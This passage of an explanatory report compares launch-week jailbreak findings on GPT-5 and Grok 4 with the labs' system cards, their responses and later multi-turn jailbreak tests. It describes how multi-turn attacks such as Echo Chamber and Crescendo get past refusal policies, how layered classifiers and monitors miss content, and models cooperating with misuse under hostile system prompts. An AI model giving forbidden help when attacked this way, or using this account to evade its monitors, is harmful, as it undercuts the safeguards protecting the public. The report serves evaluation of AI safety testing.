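OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking extra safeguards as a precaution because it thought the model was close to being able to help a novice cause severe biological harm. A classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology. If it does, a separate reasoning model checks whether the content is too dangerous to show. OpenAI can also ban the user.

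A request for a Molotov cocktail recipe should not reach the monitor, because it has nothing to do with biology. OpenAI also applied these safeguards only to gpt-5-thinking and its mini version, so NeuralTrust's GPT-5 result is even less of a test of them. The result does not show that GPT-5 would have given the same attacker instructions for a biological weapon.

The result does show that a model's training can fail, and the same weakness could matter for more dangerous subjects. Training also sometimes failed in OpenAI's own biological tests. On difficult prompts from red-teamers with relevant doctorates, gpt-5-thinking avoided unsafe answers 92.1% of the time through training alone, compared with 82.9% for o3. In another test, 19 biologists spent about 380 hours attacking the model and reported 46 potential jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that three of these contained information practically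 useful for bioweapons and that the monitor would have blocked all three.

The monitor is also imperfect, and caught 83.8% of the content it was meant to catch in a deliberately difficult test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found one jailbreak that got past every layer of protection. The institute had confidential information about the safeguards that ordinary attackers lack, and OpenAI said it was patching the flaw and that developing such an attack would in practice have led to a ban. Even so, this finding in OpenAI's card is more serious than anything NeuralTrust, SPLX or Tenable reported about GPT-5 in launch week.

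### Grok 4 had no published results to contradict

*Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reported that eight days after the launch, xAI had not answered questions about whether Grok 4 had a system card. The company did not publish one until August, so in July NeuralTrust and SPLX had no official figure for jailbreak resistance to compare their results with.

Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival lab Anthropic, called xAI's lack of safety reporting "reckless" and questioned which tests the company had run and whether it had run them properly. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, said that the company had done some safety testing, including "dangerous capability evals", but gave no results. Both could be right, because Marks was criticising the lack of published evidence and the tests Hendrycks described were unpublished.

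Tests of dangerous capabilities measure what a model can do, such as help with a weapon, while jailbreak tests like NeuralTrust's measure whether safeguards stop it from doing so. xAI could have run excellent capability tests and still known little about how Grok 4 would respond to a multi-turn attack.

OpenAI's GPT-5 card includes an outside measurement of Grok 4's capabilities. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave both companies' models a text-only set of virology questions, on which Grok 4 scored 45.8% and gpt-5-thinking 46.0%. Human experts scored 22.6% on questions from the full version of the test, chosen to suit their expertise. On this measure, Grok 4 performed about as well as a model that OpenAI had decided needed extra biological safeguards. The missing information about Grok 4's own safeguards is therefore more concerning than a jailbreak that produces a Molotov cocktail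 recipe.

xAI had also made a relevant promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. By Nolan's account, the signatories undertook to disclose their models' capabilities and inappropriate uses and to be transparent about risk assessments. Releasing Grok 4 without any published results is hard to square with that promise, whether or not anyone could jailbreak the model.

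## How the labs responded and what later tests measured

A lab can respond to a jailbreak report by acknowledging the result, disputing it, fixing the weakness or changing how it tests its models, but it can also respond without doing any of these. For example, if a child reports that the museum's chatbot reveals the hiding place, and the staff reply only that they take secrecy seriously and tested the chatbot before opening day, they haven't said whether the child is right.

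By August 2026, OpenAI and xAI were both publishing results for multi-turn jailbreak tests, but neither credited NeuralTrust or SPLX when describing those tests. The timing alone doesn't show that NeuralTrust's or SPLX's reports led to them. Similarly, if a chatbot resists an attack that worked two months earlier, its developer may have studied the report of that attack or replaced the model for some other reason.

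### OpenAI's statements in 2025

Abdullahi (2025), in *AI Security Turning Point*, reports that OpenAI and Google had both been notified of the Echo Chamber vulnerability, according to NeuralTrust's chief operating officer, Alejandro Domingo Salvador. The article appeared on 24 June, six weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5, and does not include a response from either lab.

In August an OpenAI spokesperson told CyberScoop, which had asked about SPLX's findings, that the company had tested GPT-5 with StrongReject and was "continually improving safeguards". SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* quotes a nearly identical statement. Neither statement confirms a specific result, disputes one or names a fix.

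The reference to StrongReject does little to rebut SPLX's report that GPT-5 was less safe than GPT-4o, because gpt-5-main did no better overall than GPT-4o on OpenAI's own version of that test. It doesn't address NeuralTrust's findings either, because the test did not include adaptive multi-turn attacks.

OpenAI gave two figures for external red-teaming. In SC Media's article, the company's spokesperson put the total at about 5,000 hours, so OpenAI was already using the lower figure around the time CyberScoop quoted "more than 9,000 hours" from the system card.

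Ante Gojsalic, SPLX's chief technology officer, offered CyberScoop an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's results and his company's. He said labs compete on the abilities customers most want, such as coding and science, and give security a lower priority. He suspected that OpenAI and Microsoft had chosen narrow tests with little relevance to industry. Narrow tests could explain GPT-5's low score for business alignment, since OpenAI's jailbreak test did not cover failures such as promoting a competitor. The explanation is less convincing for safety and security, because OpenAI did test for harmful content and its system card lists prompt injection, an important risk for businesses, as a red-teaming priority. Gojsalic was also guessing about the labs' tests, and SPLX sells the kind of testing he thought was missing.

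### What OpenAI changed later

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025, and its jailbreak scores improved. On the StrongReject test, the share of unsafe answers fell from 7.4% to 4.3% for non-violent crime and from 5.8% to 3.2% for violence. But OpenAI said the update was meant to help the model support people in distress, and the largest gains were in that area. In a difficult new test about delusions, psychosis and mania, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. The better jailbreak scores may have been a side effect, and they do not show whether the model became harder to break with Echo Chamber.

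There is better evidence that OpenAI fixed attacks reported by the UK AI Security Institute. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who heads the institute's red team, describes working with OpenAI on GPT-5 to find, report and fix a number of attacks. These were the institute's own attacks, so the talk does not show that OpenAI fixed the weaknesses that NeuralTrust and SPLX had reported.

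The most relevant change was to OpenAI's tests. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the company replaced its StrongReject test before launching GPT-5.4. In the new test, attackers "probe, adapt, and escalate" over a conversation, which closes the main gap that Echo Chamber had exposed in the old test. But OpenAI attributes the new test to red-teaming exercises, and it had reason to make the change even without NeuralTrust's work, since Microsoft's red team had told it before the GPT-5 launch that tailored multi-turn attacks sometimes worked.

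OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports two kinds of jailbreak test. One uses a fixed set of hostile prompts that AI attackers wrote about biology, violence and cybersecurity. OpenAI had used some of these attackers to produce training data, so it took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. Those prompts help show whether the model can resist unfamiliar attacks. The comparison with older models is less informative because the attackers had been told to break earlier GPT models, and OpenAI acknowledges that those models' lower scores are to be expected.

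The other test is multi-turn and allows a set number of attempts. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If attempts were independent, a model that fails on 1% of attempts would pass only about 37% of 100-attempt tests. NeuralTrust's launch-week reports did not give the number of attempts.

OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models on the multi-turn test. It ran both tests without the classifiers and other safeguards used in the public product, so the results reflect only the model's training. In 2026 OpenAI also described a general policy for reported jailbreaks: "we reproduce, mitigate and retest for them". Its 2025 statements included no response of this kind, but the policy does not show what OpenAI did about any particular report.

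### xAI's response and the Grok 4 model card

xAI does not appear to have replied publicly to NeuralTrust, and it is unclear whether it replied to SPLX. It had also left Fortune's questions about a system card unanswered. A year later the company, by then trading as SpaceXAI, did not respond to a request for comment about a different jailbreak, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). Silence does not show that a company did nothing. The independent tester who posted about Grok 4 on LessWrong thought xAI had added keyword filters within a week of launch, though nobody outside the company knows what prompted them.

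xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, does not mention either security company. xAI tested Grok 4 with requests that showed a clear intention to commit crimes, first without a jailbreak and then with one added to the user's message or the system prompt. A second model judged whether Grok 4 had refused. The share of requests that Grok 4 answered was between 0.00 and 0.01 in every case, or about 1% at most.

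The system prompt may explain why these results seem to contradict SPLX's. SPLX gave Grok 4 security and safety scores below 1 out of 100 without a system prompt, whereas xAI used one that contained a refusal policy and a warning about jailbreaks. xAI reports that the policy enabled Grok 4 to refuse "far more harmful requests", and SPLX found that a basic prompt raised the model's safety score to 98.81. Both sets of results suggest that Grok 4 depended heavily on its instructions. xAI did not publish an answer rate without the policy, so its card does not show how weak the model was without instructions.

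Two other differences may have contributed. xAI used filters to block some requests, including those about biological and chemical weapons, before the model could answer. It also tested the version of Grok 4 available in August, which may have had safeguards that the July version lacked.

The card reports no tests of multi-turn attacks, which is a serious gap. Under the refusal policy, Grok 4 should decline requests that show clear intent to cause severe harm, but a multi-turn attack works by keeping that intent out of any single message. Grok 4 could therefore follow the policy as written and still be led to a forbidden answer. Consistent with this, NeuralTrust's January 2026 paper reports three successful manual attacks on Grok 4 in its public chat service.

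xAI had described thousands of requests in six languages, but its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published in November, disclosed that an error had limited the earlier results to the English requests.

### Later tests of Grok

| Model | Date of card | Harmful requests answered | With a jailbreak | In long multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (developer version) | August 2025 | 0% | 0–1% | Not reported |
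| Grok 4.1 Thinking | November 2025 | 7% | 2% | Not reported |
| Grok 4.20 (single agent) | April 2026 | 0% | 0–1% | Not reported |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 0.93% | 0.04% | 1.0% |

The tests changed between cards, so the table does not show a reliable trend. Grok 4.1's 7% includes all six languages, for example, while Grok 4's 0% covers only English.

xAI reported that Grok 4.1 answered fewer requests with a jailbreak than without one, probably because the jailbreak figure counts only answers to requests the model would otherwise have refused. If so, someone who tried every request both ways would have got answers to about 9% of them. In xAI's tests, the filter that screens requests for restricted biological knowledge missed 3% of direct requests and 20% of those that included a prompt injection. These refusal, jailbreak and filter tests all used single messages.

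xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) still relies on single-turn requests and jailbreaks. For some subjects, xAI had adopted training techniques similar to OpenAI's safe-completions. Grok 4.20 answered almost none of the harmful requests in the standard test, but in a separate automated audit it cooperated with misuse in 14% of chat scenarios. A near-zero answer rate therefore says little about how a model will behave in a different kind of test.

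In the audit, when the system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of scenarios, compared with 16% for Grok 4. xAI attributed the increase to the newer model's greater ability to follow system prompts. That ability makes a good safety prompt more effective, but it also makes the model easier for a malicious developer to misuse.

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports results for multi-turn jailbreaks, including Crescendo, which NeuralTrust had combined with Echo Chamber against Grok 4. Grok 4.6 gave forbidden help in 1.0% of these multi-turn attacks. The card does not give the number of conversations or the number of attempts allowed per request. The two labs' results are not comparable because SpaceXAI tested its model with production safeguards and OpenAI tested Astra without them.

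Grok 4.6's measured resistance also depends on the choice of jailbreaks. Its failure rate was lower than Grok 4.5's on SpaceXAI's standard set (0.04% versus 0.73%) but higher on StrongReject (3.9% versus 1.5%). By publishing only one of these results, a company could truthfully describe the new model as either more or less resistant.

### How long it takes to break a model

Davies and his team look for universal jailbreaks, which are reusable methods for getting accurate, harmful information from a model. Finding one is harder than getting a single bad answer. Even so, by December 2025 they had jailbroken every model they had tested, so a yes-or-no result could not distinguish between the models.

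The models did differ in how long they took to break. One took about 10 minutes, and another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the second required 40 times as much expert effort. The institute compared two different models, which Davies did not name, so the figures do not show that GPT-5 or Grok 4 became safer.

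The effort an attack takes affects how many people can carry it out and how likely they are to be caught. A child who can learn the hiding place in two minutes will probably succeed before anyone notices, but one who needs all afternoon gives the staff many chances to step in. If attempts were independent, OpenAI's launch figures for jailbreaks on non-violent crime would mean an average of about 15 attempts to break gpt-5-main and 200 to break gpt-5-thinking, although a single success against either model would produce the same headline.

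Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". It depends on the attackers' skill and on what they already know. The 10-minute result came from a public attack that the team already knew. Once someone publishes a jailbreak that took seven hours to find, other people may be able to use it in minutes. The number of messages is an even poorer measure of effort. NeuralTrust needed three messages to jailbreak GPT-5 and Tenable needed four, but those counts leave out any failed conversations.

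How hard a model is to jailbreak also depends heavily on the subject of the request. Davies's team needed about five hours to get one model to help with biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. He said this is why a model can look robust in its system card and then appear in embarrassing posts soon after release. The launch-week reports on GPT-5 fit this pattern, because OpenAI had concentrated its strongest safeguards on biology and the testers sought instructions for making a Molotov cocktail.

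Protection also varied between companies. Some of their latest models took about 30 minutes to break, and others took about five hours. Davies attributes the improvements mainly to deliberate investment in safeguards. In a public attack competition, models' scores on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. Davies's data suggest that benchmark results are a poor guide to security, though Gojsalic told CyberScoop he had expected GPT-5 to be more secure because of its results.

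The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report published in May, describes how Davies's team at the institute got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. This shows that a leading lab's safeguards could still fail after less than a day of expert work. It does not show that safeguards had weakened since the seven-hour result, because the models differed and the subjects may have too.
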